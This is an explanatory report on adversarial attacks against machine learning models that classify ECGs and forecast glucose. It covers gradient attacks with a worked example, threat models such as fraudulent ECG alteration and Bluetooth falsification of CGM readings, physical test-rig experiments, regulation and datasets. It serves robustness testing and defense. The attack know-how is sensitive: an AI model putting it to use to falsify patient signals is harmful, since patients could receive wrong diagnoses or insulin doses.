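# Adversarial robustness of machine learning models that read ECG and glucose signals

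## ECG and glucose signals, the models that read them, and adversarial examples

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as voltage over time. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a worn sensor that reports the glucose level under the skin every one to five minutes. Machine learning models classify ECGs by heart rhythm or disease, and they forecast glucose so that a person or an insulin pump can act before it goes too low or too high. Small deliberate changes to the input can make these models err, even though the patient's heart or blood sugar has not changed. The study of adversarial robustness covers how to find such changes, measure a model's resistance to them, and increase that resistance. Most of its methods come from work on images, and not all of them apply directly to medical signals.

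### The electrocardiogram

Electrodes on the skin pick up the electrical activity that spreads through the heart at each beat. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) explains that the trace of a healthy rhythm shows a P wave when the upper chambers (atria) activate, a QRS complex when the lower chambers (ventricles) activate, and a T wave when the ventricles recover. The P wave reaches about 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts (mV), the T wave 0.1 to 0.3 mV and the QRS complex about 1 mV, according to *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*, and none lasts longer than about 160 milliseconds. *Initial Study Using Electrocardiogram for Authentication and Identification* gives 2 to 3 mV as the upper end for the QRS complex. A change of 0.1 mV is therefore small compared with a QRS complex but can be as large as a P wave.

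Each ECG lead shows the same heartbeat from a different direction. *Ventricular Depolarization Abnormalities and Their Role in Cardiac Risk Stratification* reports that a standard hospital ECG derives 12 leads from 10 electrodes and takes 250 to 1,000 samples a second, while portable Holter monitors take around 200. Ten seconds of a 12-lead ECG at 500 samples a second contain 60,000 numbers. Watches and implanted recorders often use a single lead.

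The usual task is classification, in which a model assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list and outputs the most probable one. Much of the research uses data from the 2017 PhysioNet Challenge, a public competition with 8,528 single-lead recordings of roughly 9 to 60 seconds and four labels: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a disordered, abnormally rapid firing of the atria), other rhythm, and noise. Only 758 recordings show atrial fibrillation, compared with 5,076 that show normal rhythm. A Chinese competition a year later used 12 leads and nine classes. Other models detect heart attacks or blocks in the heart's conduction. Convolutional networks, which slide short learned filters along the signal, are the most common type of model in the field.

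### Continuous glucose monitoring

A CGM sensor sits under the skin of the arm or abdomen and measures glucose in the fluid between cells. Glucose takes time to pass from the blood into that fluid. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* (Colobatiu, Mihaiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay at 5 to 15 minutes, and it matters most after meals and during exercise, when glucose is changing fast. In the United States, glucose is measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A reading below 70 is hypoglycemia, and one above 180 is commonly considered hyperglycemia.

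The readings also carry a good deal of error. The standard measure is the mean absolute relative difference, the average absolute gap between the sensor and a reference test as a percentage of the reference. *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* gives 10 to 12 percent as the expected value. *Analytical Performance of the FreeStyle Libre 2 Glucose Sensor* reports 12.9 percent for that common sensor in healthy men. The sensor tended to read low, averaging 144.3 mg/dL at one time point when fingerstick samples averaged 159.9. A perturbation of 15 mg/dL would be hard to distinguish from this error by size alone.

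Models use CGM data mainly to forecast glucose, which is a regression task because the output is a number on a continuous scale. For example, in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, Tan and McBeth (2026) predicted glucose 30 and 60 minutes ahead from five-minute glucose readings, insulin doses, carbohydrate intake and one other series, such as heart rate. In *A Review on Machine Learning Approaches for the Prediction of Glucose Levels*, Cinar, van den Boom and Maleshkova (2026) found that these two horizons were the most popular. In the studies they tabulate, the root mean square error at 30 minutes mostly falls between about 6 and 21 mg/dL, and it usually grows with the horizon. Because the studies use different patients, a lower error does not necessarily mean a better model. Other models are classifiers that predict whether hypoglycemia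 will occur within some period.

What happens next depends on the device. A forecast may set off an alarm. In automated insulin delivery, a control algorithm takes the CGM readings, predicts glucose (most commonly 30 to 60 minutes ahead) and adjusts a pump, often every five minutes, as *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* describes. Even without a forecast, the reading itself enters the dose. The standard meal calculation, which *Explainable cluster-based learning for prediction of postprandial glycemic events* sets out, is

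$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{CR} + \frac{\text{reading} - \text{target}}{CF}$$

where $CR$ is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers and $CF$ is the fall in glucose that one unit causes. With a $CF$ of 40 mg/dL, a reading that is 80 mg/dL too high adds two units that the patient does not need.

### Changing a class and moving a number

An attack on an ECG classifier either changes the most probable label or fails. If a recording is near the boundary between two labels, a small change to the signal is enough. Some of the resulting errors are more harmful than others. For example, if a model labels atrial fibrillation as normal, the patient may go untreated and have a stroke.

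A glucose forecaster has no such boundary. Almost any change to the input shifts the forecast a little, and a shift of 3 mg/dL is clinically unimportant. The harm depends on both the size and direction of the shift. A forecast that is too high can lead to excess insulin and hypoglycemia, while one that is too low can suppress a dose or cause a false alarm. Boundaries appear only when the forecast is compared with the alarm limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a forecast near either limit is as vulnerable to small input changes as a borderline ECG.

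The attacker also has far fewer numbers to alter in CGM data. Two hours of readings at five-minute intervals contain 24, while a hospital ECG contains tens of thousands. This difference greatly affects the mathematics below.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model makes an error, even though the correct answer has not changed. If an attacker distorts a normal ECG until it really looks like atrial fibrillation, the correct answer has changed, so a model that answers "atrial fibrillation" is correct and the distorted ECG is not an adversarial example.

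In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), Han, Hu and colleagues attacked a 13-layer convolutional network, a winning entry in the 2017 PhysioNet Challenge, using perturbations smoothed to look physiologically plausible. The attack changed the network's label for 74 percent of the test ECGs it had classified correctly. Two clinicians compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged an average of 246.5 pairs to belong to the same class.

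A clinician cannot run the same check on a glucose trace, because the readings alone do not show whether the actual glucose value is different. The patient's actual glucose determines the correct answer, and false readings do not change it until someone doses insulin based on them. Confirming the second condition therefore requires a reference measurement, the original readings or a simulated patient.

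Some researchers use the term more broadly. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, counts as adversarial any method of crafting data to influence an algorithm, including picking the most favourable of several genuine images. By that standard, a clinic that recorded five ECG strips and submitted the one most likely to justify a procedure would be carrying out an attack. The formulas below use the narrower definition, which requires a change to the signal.

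### Two standard attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean signal, a list of samples; $y$ is the correct answer; and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, which stay fixed. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per sample, equal to the rate at which the loss rises as that sample rises. The sign function replaces each entry with $+1$, $-1$ or $0$, according to its sign. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the most that any one sample may move, in mV or mg/dL. The attack shifts every sample by the full budget in whichever direction makes the answer worse.

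Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $x^t$ is the signal after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The symbol $\Pi$ is the projection: if a step has carried a sample outside the budget, the projection moves it back to the nearest allowed value. With a limit of $\varepsilon$ per sample, that is simple clipping.

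A toy case shows one update. Take three samples from a normal heartbeat, one each from the P wave, the QRS peak and the T wave: $x = (0.10,\ 1.00,\ 0.20)$ mV. Suppose a model computes the score

$$z = -8x_1 + x_2 + 4x_3 - 1.4$$

and answers "atrial fibrillation" when $z$ is above zero. (The weights are invented, but the negative first one has a basis in medicine, because P waves disappear in atrial fibrillation.) The clean score is $-0.8 + 1.0 + 0.8 - 1.4 = -0.4$, so the answer is "normal", which is correct. Making the answer worse means raising $z$, so the gradient has the same signs as the weights: $(-,+,+)$. With a budget of 0.05 mV, FGSM gives $(0.05,\ 1.05,\ 0.25)$ and a score of $-0.4 + 1.05 + 1.0 - 1.4 = 0.25$. The answer is now "atrial fibrillation".

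PGD with a step of 0.03 mV first reaches $(0.07,\ 1.03,\ 0.23)$, where the score is $-0.01$, just short. A second step would reach $(0.04,\ 1.06,\ 0.26)$, which is 0.06 mV from the original in every sample, so the projection brings it back to $(0.05,\ 1.05,\ 0.25)$. The two attacks give the same result here because the model is linear and its gradient never changes sign. In a deep network the gradient changes from step to step, and PGD finds errors that a single step misses because it corrects its direction each time.

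No sample in this example moved by more than half a millimetre on standard ECG paper. But the P-wave sample lost half its height, and a cardiologist might well object that the correct answer is now less clear. A small perturbation budget therefore does not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes work by adding up their effects in a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the FGSM perturbation moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the length of the signal, even though the limit on the change to each sample, $\varepsilon$, stays the same. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness. This suggests that a long ECG gives an attacker more leverage than 24 glucose readings do, although a forecaster that relies heavily on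 the last two or three readings may be vulnerable without this accumulation.

The same formulas apply to a forecasting model with a different $L$, such as the squared difference between the forecast and the true value. An attacker who wants a high forecast can instead follow the gradient of the forecast.

PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). The case for it is empirical. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They worked with handwritten digits and small photographs, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive for ECG and glucose models.

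### When the attack happens and what the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD are evasion attacks, which change the input to a trained model. Poisoning attacks change the training data, for instance by inserting mislabelled ECGs, so that the trained model is faulty. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes this distinction in its taxonomy of attacks and also classifies attackers by their knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between.

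Both formulas use the model's gradient, so the attacker needs white-box access. An attacker without it can train a substitute model, create adversarial examples against that model, and send them to the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks useful mainly as worst-case tests.

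### How the concern reached medicine

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (April 2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked three image classifiers that they had built to resemble leading medical ones, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. White-box PGD reduced accuracy from 88 to 95 percent to zero on all three. Examples transferred from a separately trained model reduced it to between 0.01 and 37.9 percent. They called this second attack black-box, but the two models shared an architecture, so it is gray-box in NIST's terms. They expected fraud to be the motive, since insurers might one day demand an algorithm's confirmation before paying. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) shifted the emphasis from medical images to insurance claims, where providers already choose billing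 codes based partly on what insurers will pay. One of its hypothetical cases is a clinical trial in which a company adds noise to patients' wearable data after treatment. The researchers had found no sophisticated attack of this kind in actual health care. Asked whether such attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in medicine, Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" and listed other concerns, starting with shifts in the data.

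### Noise, faults and new patients

Models fail far more often for ordinary reasons than because of adversarial examples, and a tester has to distinguish the two. ECGs pick up muscle tremor, baseline sway, mains interference and electrode noise, all of which *The Danish Nationwide Electrocardiogram (ECG) Cohort* lists among its quality checks. Such noise can be much larger than an adversarial perturbation and still do less harm, because it is unrelated to the model's gradient and its effects mostly cancel. In the toy example, randomly shifting each sample up or down by 0.05 mV flips the answer for two of the eight possible combinations of signs. With 5,000 equally weighted samples, random shifts would typically move the score only about 1/70 as far as FGSM does, so they would be very unlikely to flip the answer unless the recording was already borderline. Training on random noise also gives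 little protection against FGSM. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on random noise of the same size, it still misclassified 86.2 percent of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4 percent without the noise.

Sensor faults also push readings in a particular direction, but nobody chose that direction to mislead the model. The drug hydroxyurea makes some Dexcom glucose sensors read falsely high, as Colobatiu and colleagues note, and a model that forecasts glucose from those readings will err for as long as the patient takes the drug. The patient may be unable to distinguish the result from an attack. The remedy is different, though, because the fault has a known cause and repeats, whereas an attacker can adapt.

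Researchers disagree about how likely natural variation is to produce adversarial inputs. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues write that the adversarial noise in their example has a "near-zero probability of occurring by chance". Wiedeman and Wang reply, in effect, that recording conditions don't vary purely by chance, so a new device or setting could shift signals in the very directions in which a model is weak. Han and colleagues added smoothed random noise to adversarial ECGs and found that most stayed adversarial, which shows that these inputs are not isolated points. But they started from signals that an attack had already altered, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary recordings are adversarial.

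A model's accuracy can also fall when the population or equipment changes, even if no individual signal is perturbed. A model trained at one hospital may later be used on older patients, patients with other diseases, or recordings from another manufacturer's equipment. Testing for this requires fresh, correctly labelled data from the new setting. A high score against PGD is not a substitute, because PGD only explores small changes to recordings that the tester already has.

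## Choosing which attacker to test against

A robustness score holds only for the attacker assumed in the test. PGD with a budget of 0.05 mV, for example, represents an attacker who knows the model's parameters and can alter every sample of the recording by up to that amount. Whether such an attacker could exist depends on the equipment between the patient and the model, so choosing an attacker starts with examining that equipment.

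### From the sensor to the decision

Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, describe a typical path for glucose readings. The monitor sends them over Bluetooth to a phone app, the app passes them to a cloud server where the model runs, and the result goes back to the phone's screen or to an insulin pump. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, expect ECGs from wearable devices to follow a similar path that ends with a doctor instead of a pump.

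An attacker who targets the device on a patient's body usually needs physical access to it. Someone who can reach an ECG recorder can add a voltage to the signal before the recorder digitises it. Patients have this access while they wear the device, hospital staff have it before they hand the device over, and manufacturers have the most. A CGM sensor also stores its readings, so an attacker who can write to its memory can replace them before they leave the sensor.

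An attacker on the radio link has to be within range. The easiest attack is replay, in which the attacker records genuine messages and sends them again. In *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, Niu and Lam (2025) rate it as needing little capability because the attacker doesn't have to decrypt the messages. It works if the receiver does not check that a message is new. Inventing readings is harder, since the attacker must also get past any encryption and authentication. Two early insulin delivery products had no standard cryptography. Newer ones use it, but Niu and Lam still consider the Bluetooth Low Energy protocol, which many of these devices use, vulnerable to both replay and false readings.

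Malware on the phone might alter the readings, or it might only be able to read what the app stores. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that even read access can make another weakness worse. An attacker who knows meal times and recent insulin doses can work out which false glucose values would be physiologically possible, and a model is more likely to accept those as valid input.

An attacker who breaks into the cloud server can reach the records of many patients at once. If the manufacturer retrains the model on recent data, the attacker can also poison the training set. ECGs are easier to attack just before the upload, when a clinic employee can edit the stored file without time pressure and choose the value of every sample.

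An attacker who can change the written report or the pump's commands doesn't need to fool the model. When an attacker does fool the model, the outcome depends on whether anyone catches the error. A cardiologist who looks at the trace may overrule the label, but Elnawawy and colleagues give reasons not to rely on this. Patients with the same condition vary widely, and the reviewer may have no earlier recordings for comparison. At home there may be no reviewer. Pumps cap the size of a dose, and some suspend insulin when the glucose reading falls too low, but a false reading that stays above the threshold won't trigger the suspension.

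Manufacturers often overlook the early part of this path. Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 of the 521 machine learning devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by late 2022. Even the manufacturers that assessed security rarely considered the sensors and other equipment that customers connect. One of the 20, an ECG analysis platform, was compatible with some portable monitors that had a known weakness a nearby attacker could exploit.

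### A written threat model

A threat model describes the attacker in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. It needs only four entries. The goal is the specific error that counts as a success. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model and the patient. Reach is which channels the attacker can read, which they can alter, and for how long. Limits are the perturbation budget and any checks the altered signal must pass. The table gives these entries for two plausible attackers, with illustrative numerical budgets.

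| | ECG classifier | Glucose forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make a normal recording read as atrial fibrillation, to justify a paid procedure | Keep the 30-minute forecast above 70 mg/dL when glucose is about to fall below it, so that no alarm sounds |
| Knowledge | Knows the whole model (white-box) | Sees forecasts, meals and insulin doses, but not the model's parameters (black-box) |
| Reach | Can alter every sample of one stored recording before upload, with no time pressure | Can alter CGM readings only, over Bluetooth, for two hours (24 readings) |
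| Limits | At most 0.02 mV per sample, at frequencies the recorder's filter lets through; a cardiologist must still read the trace as normal | At most 15 mg/dL per reading; no jump between readings that would make the sensor or app reject them |

The glucose column takes its attacker's knowledge and reach from Elnawawy and colleagues. Their attack was more ambitious and aimed to make the model forecast hyperglycemia for patients whose glucose was normal or low. Hiding an approaching low needs a smaller change, because the forecast only has to stay above the nearby threshold for low glucose.

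Small differences in what an attacker can see and alter can change the test considerably. The clinic employee sees the whole ECG recording and can fit the perturbation to it. Someone who injects a signal at the electrode cannot see upcoming heartbeats, so the tester needs a single perturbation that works on any beat. The Bluetooth attacker cannot see later readings or revise a reading after sending it, so a test that optimises all 24 glucose readings together overstates what this attacker could do. An attacker who can also alter the insulin records can make them agree with the altered glucose readings, which calls for a separate test.

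The assumption about what the attacker knows is the hardest to justify, since a secret model may leak or an attacker may build a good substitute. It is sensible to run the white-box test as well and report it as a worst case, not as the expected attack.

### Two physical experiments

Ono and colleagues tested their adversarial examples on a person, whereas most adversarial examples for medical signals exist only as altered files. They had full knowledge of the target model, a convolutional network that sorts single heartbeats into five classes with 93.4 percent accuracy on test data. They optimised two short waveforms, one to make any beat look like a premature beat from above the ventricles (class S) and the other to make it look like a premature beat from the ventricles (class V). Each waveform had to work wherever it landed within a beat, survive a filter that keeps only 0.5 to 50 hertz,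 and stay small enough that the software dividing the ECG into beats would not count it as an extra beat.

In simulation, the two waveforms succeeded 65.4 and 56.2 percent of the time. The researchers then added them, through a wired connection, to the ECG of one healthy volunteer. They ran 120-second trials, ten with 40 injections of the first waveform, ten with 40 injections of the second, and ten with no injections. On average, the first waveform produced about five additional S beats per trial and the second about three additional V beats, so the success rates were roughly 13 and 8 percent, far lower than in simulation.

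The experiment shows that a perturbation optimised against a particular model can keep some of its effect in real electronics. However, the classifier already misread about 7.8 percent of the volunteer's beats with no attack, or about a dozen per trial, which is more than the five errors the attack added. The experiment also did not test an arbitrary waveform of the same size. Each waveform did add beats of the class it targeted, which suggests that its shape mattered, but a plain bump might have caused some of the same errors. The waveforms were large, at about 19 and 40 percent of the height of a beat. On a beat 1 mV high, the smaller one is as tall as a P wave. A handful of mislabelled beats in two minutes also may not change a patient's diagnosis.

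For the more recent glucose experiment, described in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026) built a test rig at Imperial College London's Singapore centre and Nanyang Technological University. A simulator calculates a virtual patient's glucose level each minute, and pumps mix a solution to that concentration and pass it over a commercial CGM sensor. The sensor's readings go through a phone to OpenAPS, an open-source dosing algorithm, and the dose it calculates feeds back into the simulator. This lets the researchers interfere with a working device without endangering anyone.

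Bird and colleagues used a phone app to overwrite the sensor's readings with higher values for part of the run. They simulated one virtual adult eating one 60-gram meal, repeated three times. The sensor's mean error rose from 3.6 percent to 18.8 percent, and OpenAPS suggested more insulin than in the normal runs. The attack occasionally lapsed and let true readings through, causing sudden drops in the trace. The sensor did not shut itself off, though sensors typically do when readings look anomalous or change too fast. Bird and colleagues disclosed the attack to the manufacturer.

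This is plain false data injection. OpenAPS calculates doses from fixed equations, without a learned forecaster, and nobody optimised the false values against a model. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about adversarial perturbations. It does show that an attacker can get the access that the glucose column of the table assumes, on at least one commercial sensor, and that the false values change the dose. Bird and colleagues discuss hypoglycemia as a possible consequence but do not report that it occurred in the virtual patient.

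The mean sensor error also gives little information about the attack. Bird and colleagues cite a mean error of 20 percent as a clinical criterion, and the sensor under attack still met it. An unattacked sensor with the same mean error would err in both directions, whereas the false readings here all pushed the dose upwards.

### The objection that simpler attacks suffice

The main objection to testing against adversarial perturbations at all is that anyone who can alter the readings can just send false ones. Bird and colleagues got more insulin out of the algorithm without using a gradient. In the earlier dose example, a reading 80 mg/dL too high added two units of insulin with no machine learning involved. Similarly, a clinic employee who wants a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation could upload another patient's recording.

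In the test rig, the altered readings jumped about and the sensor accepted them anyway, which is evidence against the idea that automatic checks would catch such crude changes. An attacker has no reason to be subtle with that device. Better checks would give attackers a reason to use perturbations that exploit the model, which can be very small. Niu and Lam describe a 2024 experiment by Chang and colleagues on an insulin controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which changes of about 1 mg/dL led to disproportionate harm over time. However, that attacker needed to read or estimate the controller's weights, which is much harder than sending a false reading of 400.

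Human review gives attackers a stronger reason to keep their changes subtle, especially for ECGs. Ono and colleagues concede that their altered recordings would make a specialist suspicious. An attacker who expects a specialist to look therefore needs smaller perturbations, closer to the smoothed ones that Han and colleagues showed to clinicians. Those so far exist only in digital files. Few people could spot a false glucose trace by eye, but they can check it against a fingerstick test, which would probably reveal an error of 80 mg/dL but usually not one of 15 mg/dL.

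The choice of attacker also depends on motive. Someone who wants to injure a patient needs the false readings to last only until the pump delivers the insulin, but someone committing fraud needs the record to pass an audit months later. Another patient's ECG may not match the claimant's earlier recordings, while a slightly altered version of the claimant's own ECG will. Ono and colleagues list patients, hospital staff, device manufacturers and outside companies such as insurers as possible fraudsters. They conclude that hospital staff are the most likely to succeed, because they handle the device and may learn how the model works.

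These tests are also useful if nobody ever attacks the model. A search for the worst perturbation within 15 mg/dL measures how far a forecast can go wrong when readings are off by up to that much, whatever the cause. A forecaster that withstands every such perturbation also withstands a sensor that reads a steady 15 mg/dL low. Any failure PGD finds is real, but it may miss the worst case, so it cannot prove that a forecaster withstands every perturbation.

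Tests of glucose forecasters should probably start with constant offsets, replayed segments and plainly false values, because these attacks require less knowledge and already work. Optimised perturbations can then be added as a worst case. When an ECG classifier's output triggers a payment, however, the person with a motive to attack it may also have the ECG file, time to alter it and a reason to keep the changes subtle, so white-box tests should be in the plan from the start.

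### Attacks on patients and faults in sensors

None of the 16 entries in Niu and Lam's table of documented attacks on insulin delivery systems is an attack on an actual patient. Fourteen come from research papers. The other two, which they label "real-world", are a 2018 notice from the manufacturer Medtronic that someone nearby could copy a remote control's signals to deliver insulin, and a 2023 recall of pumps that someone nearby could control wirelessly. Neither reports that anyone exploited the weakness, and both concern commands to the pump rather than a model's inputs.

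This does not prove that no attack has happened. Niu and Lam's literature search ended in February 2025, and a patient harmed by false readings would probably blame a bad sensor. Criminals have disrupted medical care by other means. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) cites the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals and medical devices worldwide, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Those attacks made systems unavailable without needing to mislead a model.

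Accidental faults, however, have documented harms. Bird and colleagues describe a recent recall of CGM sensors from one production line that gave falsely low readings. Patients had high glucose for days without knowing it, and the reports included 736 severe adverse events and 7 deaths. An attacker could choose the same error, since falsely low readings lead a person or a pump to withhold insulin. A tester can reproduce this error by applying a negative offset for days. The two-hour window in the table above is too short to capture it.

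### What regulators ask for

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance dates from 3 February 2026 and replaces a version from June 2025. It recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model covering the whole system around the device, including the supply chain and the other products it connects to, and state their assumptions. One example it gives is to assume that hospital networks are hostile, with an adversary who can "alter, drop, and replay packets". If a model receives ECGs over such a network, this adversary can change its input.

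In its guidance, the FDA also considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack from historical data, so it asks how exploitable a weakness is. If a tester has exploited a weakness, the agency expects that to become easier for others over the life of the device. By this reasoning, a manufacturer could not dismiss the attack on the test rig on the grounds that no patient has suffered one.

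The guidance is not binding, but section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is part of its legal basis, is. Since 29 March 2023, that section has required manufacturers to include cybersecurity information in most applications to market a "cyber device", a term that covers devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The information includes a list of software components and evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance of security.

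The FDA names evasion and poisoning in a separate document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft issued in January 2025 and marked "Not for Implementation". It was still a draft in August 2026, according to the security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber. Reviewers appear to be asking about these threats anyway. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in security questions specific to machine learning, even for products whose only connection is a USB port.

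European law is more explicit about adversarial examples. Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks providers must take measures against. A legal analysis, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), concludes that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. On that reading, the law would cover faulty sensors as well as attackers. Article 15 does not set a perturbation budget or name a test, and it leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Its cybersecurity paragraph refers to "unauthorised third parties", which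 fits the Bluetooth attacker better than a clinic employee who edits a recording they are authorised to handle.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets 2 August 2028 as the starting date for high-risk systems in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own EU safety law. A system on the market by then falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The regulation also lets the Commission limit particular requirements where the product's own law gives equal protection.

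A manufacturer now designing an ECG classifier or glucose forecaster can't be sure that Article 15 will ever bind it directly, even after the 2028 date, because the EU is also revising its medical device law. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission's December 2025 proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. In September 2026, with negotiations still under way, the German TÜV association, whose members test and certify products, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could remove medical devices from the AI Act's regime.

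## Obtaining patient signals: public datasets, licences and privacy law

After choosing an attacker, a tester needs patient recordings to attack. Permission to use a recording in private does not always include permission to publish an altered copy. Glucose data are harder to get than ECGs. Anyone can download the four ECG datasets that robustness studies commonly use, whereas the most widely used glucose dataset covers 12 people and is available only on request.

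### What the datasets contain

*MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005) describes the oldest ECG dataset, a set of 48 two-channel recordings made at a Boston hospital between 1975 and 1979. Two cardiologists checked the beat labels in every recording. The compilers chose 25 of the recordings because they contained uncommon arrhythmias, so a model's error rate on this database does not estimate its error rate on ordinary patients.

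The 2017 PhysioNet Challenge recordings (CinC 2017) came from people who had bought a handheld ECG device. The organisers kept 3,658 test recordings private, according to *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms using a Cloud-based artificial intelligence platform*. Researchers therefore make their own test sets from the 8,528 public recordings, so accuracy "on the test set" may refer to different recordings in different papers. The files carry no patient numbers, so nobody can ensure that all of one person's recordings are in the same training or test set. The organisers also revised the labels during the competition. The later version has 758 recordings of atrial fibrillation, while the version in *A meta-learning method with reduced data requirements for training and updating deep learning models on wearable devices* has 771. Testers should state which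 version of the labels they used.

PTB-XL, a German dataset, avoids most of these problems. In *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2022) divide the data into ten parts, keeping each patient's recordings in the same part. At least one person has reviewed each record in the two parts they recommend for validation and testing. However, the recordings date from 1989 to 1996 and all come from one manufacturer's devices.

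The largest set is MIMIC-IV-ECG (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which has about 800,000 recordings. The download includes the ECG machines' automatic readings. Cardiologists reported on about 600,000 of the recordings, but the download doesn't include their reports, only the numbers needed to link to them. A test that uses the machine readings as labels measures whether an attack makes the model's output differ from another algorithm's, which may be wrong.

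Glucose forecasters need no diagnostic labels, because the reading 30 minutes later serves as the correct answer. The datasets differ more in what else they record. OhioT1DM also records insulin doses, meals, exercise, sleep and fingerstick tests (Marling, 2020, *The OhioT1DM Dataset for Blood Glucose Level Prediction*). REPLACE-BG comes from a clinical trial that tested whether adults could safely rely on a CGM without fingersticks (Cinar and Maleshkova, 2025, *Presenting DiaData for Research on Type 1 Diabetes*). *Glucose-ML* (Prioleau, Lu and Cui, 2025) brings together ten datasets, three of which also have their own rows in the table.

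| Dataset | People | Length | Labels or other data | Access | Licence or terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | 47 | 48 recordings of about 30 minutes | About 110,000 labelled beats | Open download | Open Data Commons Attribution (ODC-By) |
| CinC 2017 | Not published | 8,528 recordings of 9 to 61 seconds | Four rhythm classes | Open download | ODC-By |
| PTB-XL | 18,869 | 21,799 recordings of 10 seconds | 71 types of ECG statement | Open download | Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY 4.0) |
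| MIMIC-IV-ECG | Nearly 160,000 | About 800,000 recordings of 10 seconds | Machine readings | Open download | Open Database License (ODbL) |
| OhioT1DM | 12 | 8 weeks each | Insulin, meals, activity | Emailed request | Data use agreement (see below) |
| REPLACE-BG | 226 | 6-month trial | Insulin | Download from the Jaeb Center, which ran the trial | Jaeb's terms |
| DiaTrend | 54 | 31 to 1,907 days each | Insulin for 17 people | Controlled | Data use agreement |
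| AI-READI, version 2 | 1,067 | 2 to 13 days each | Diabetes status | Controlled | Data use agreement |
| Glucose-ML, ten datasets | 2,559 | 2 to 1,907 days each | Varies | Five open, five controlled | Set by each dataset |

### Four levels of access

Anyone can download an open dataset, subject to the conditions of its licence. A restricted dataset can become open. PhysioNet, which hosts all four ECG datasets, opened MIMIC-IV-ECG to everyone after Gow and colleagues removed what they considered the sensitive part, the cardiologists' free-text reports.

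To use a dataset that requires registration, users must give their name and accept a set of terms online. VitalDB, a collection of patient-monitoring signals, is one such dataset. *Shape and amplitude decoupling in pulsatile physiological signal synthesis and its evaluation* reports that VitalDB's terms limit use to research and development and run for five years.

A signed data use agreement binds the user more firmly, and some repositories also require training. To get the hospital records that go with the MIMIC ECGs, a researcher must complete a course on research with human data and sign PhysioNet's agreement, as *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* describes.

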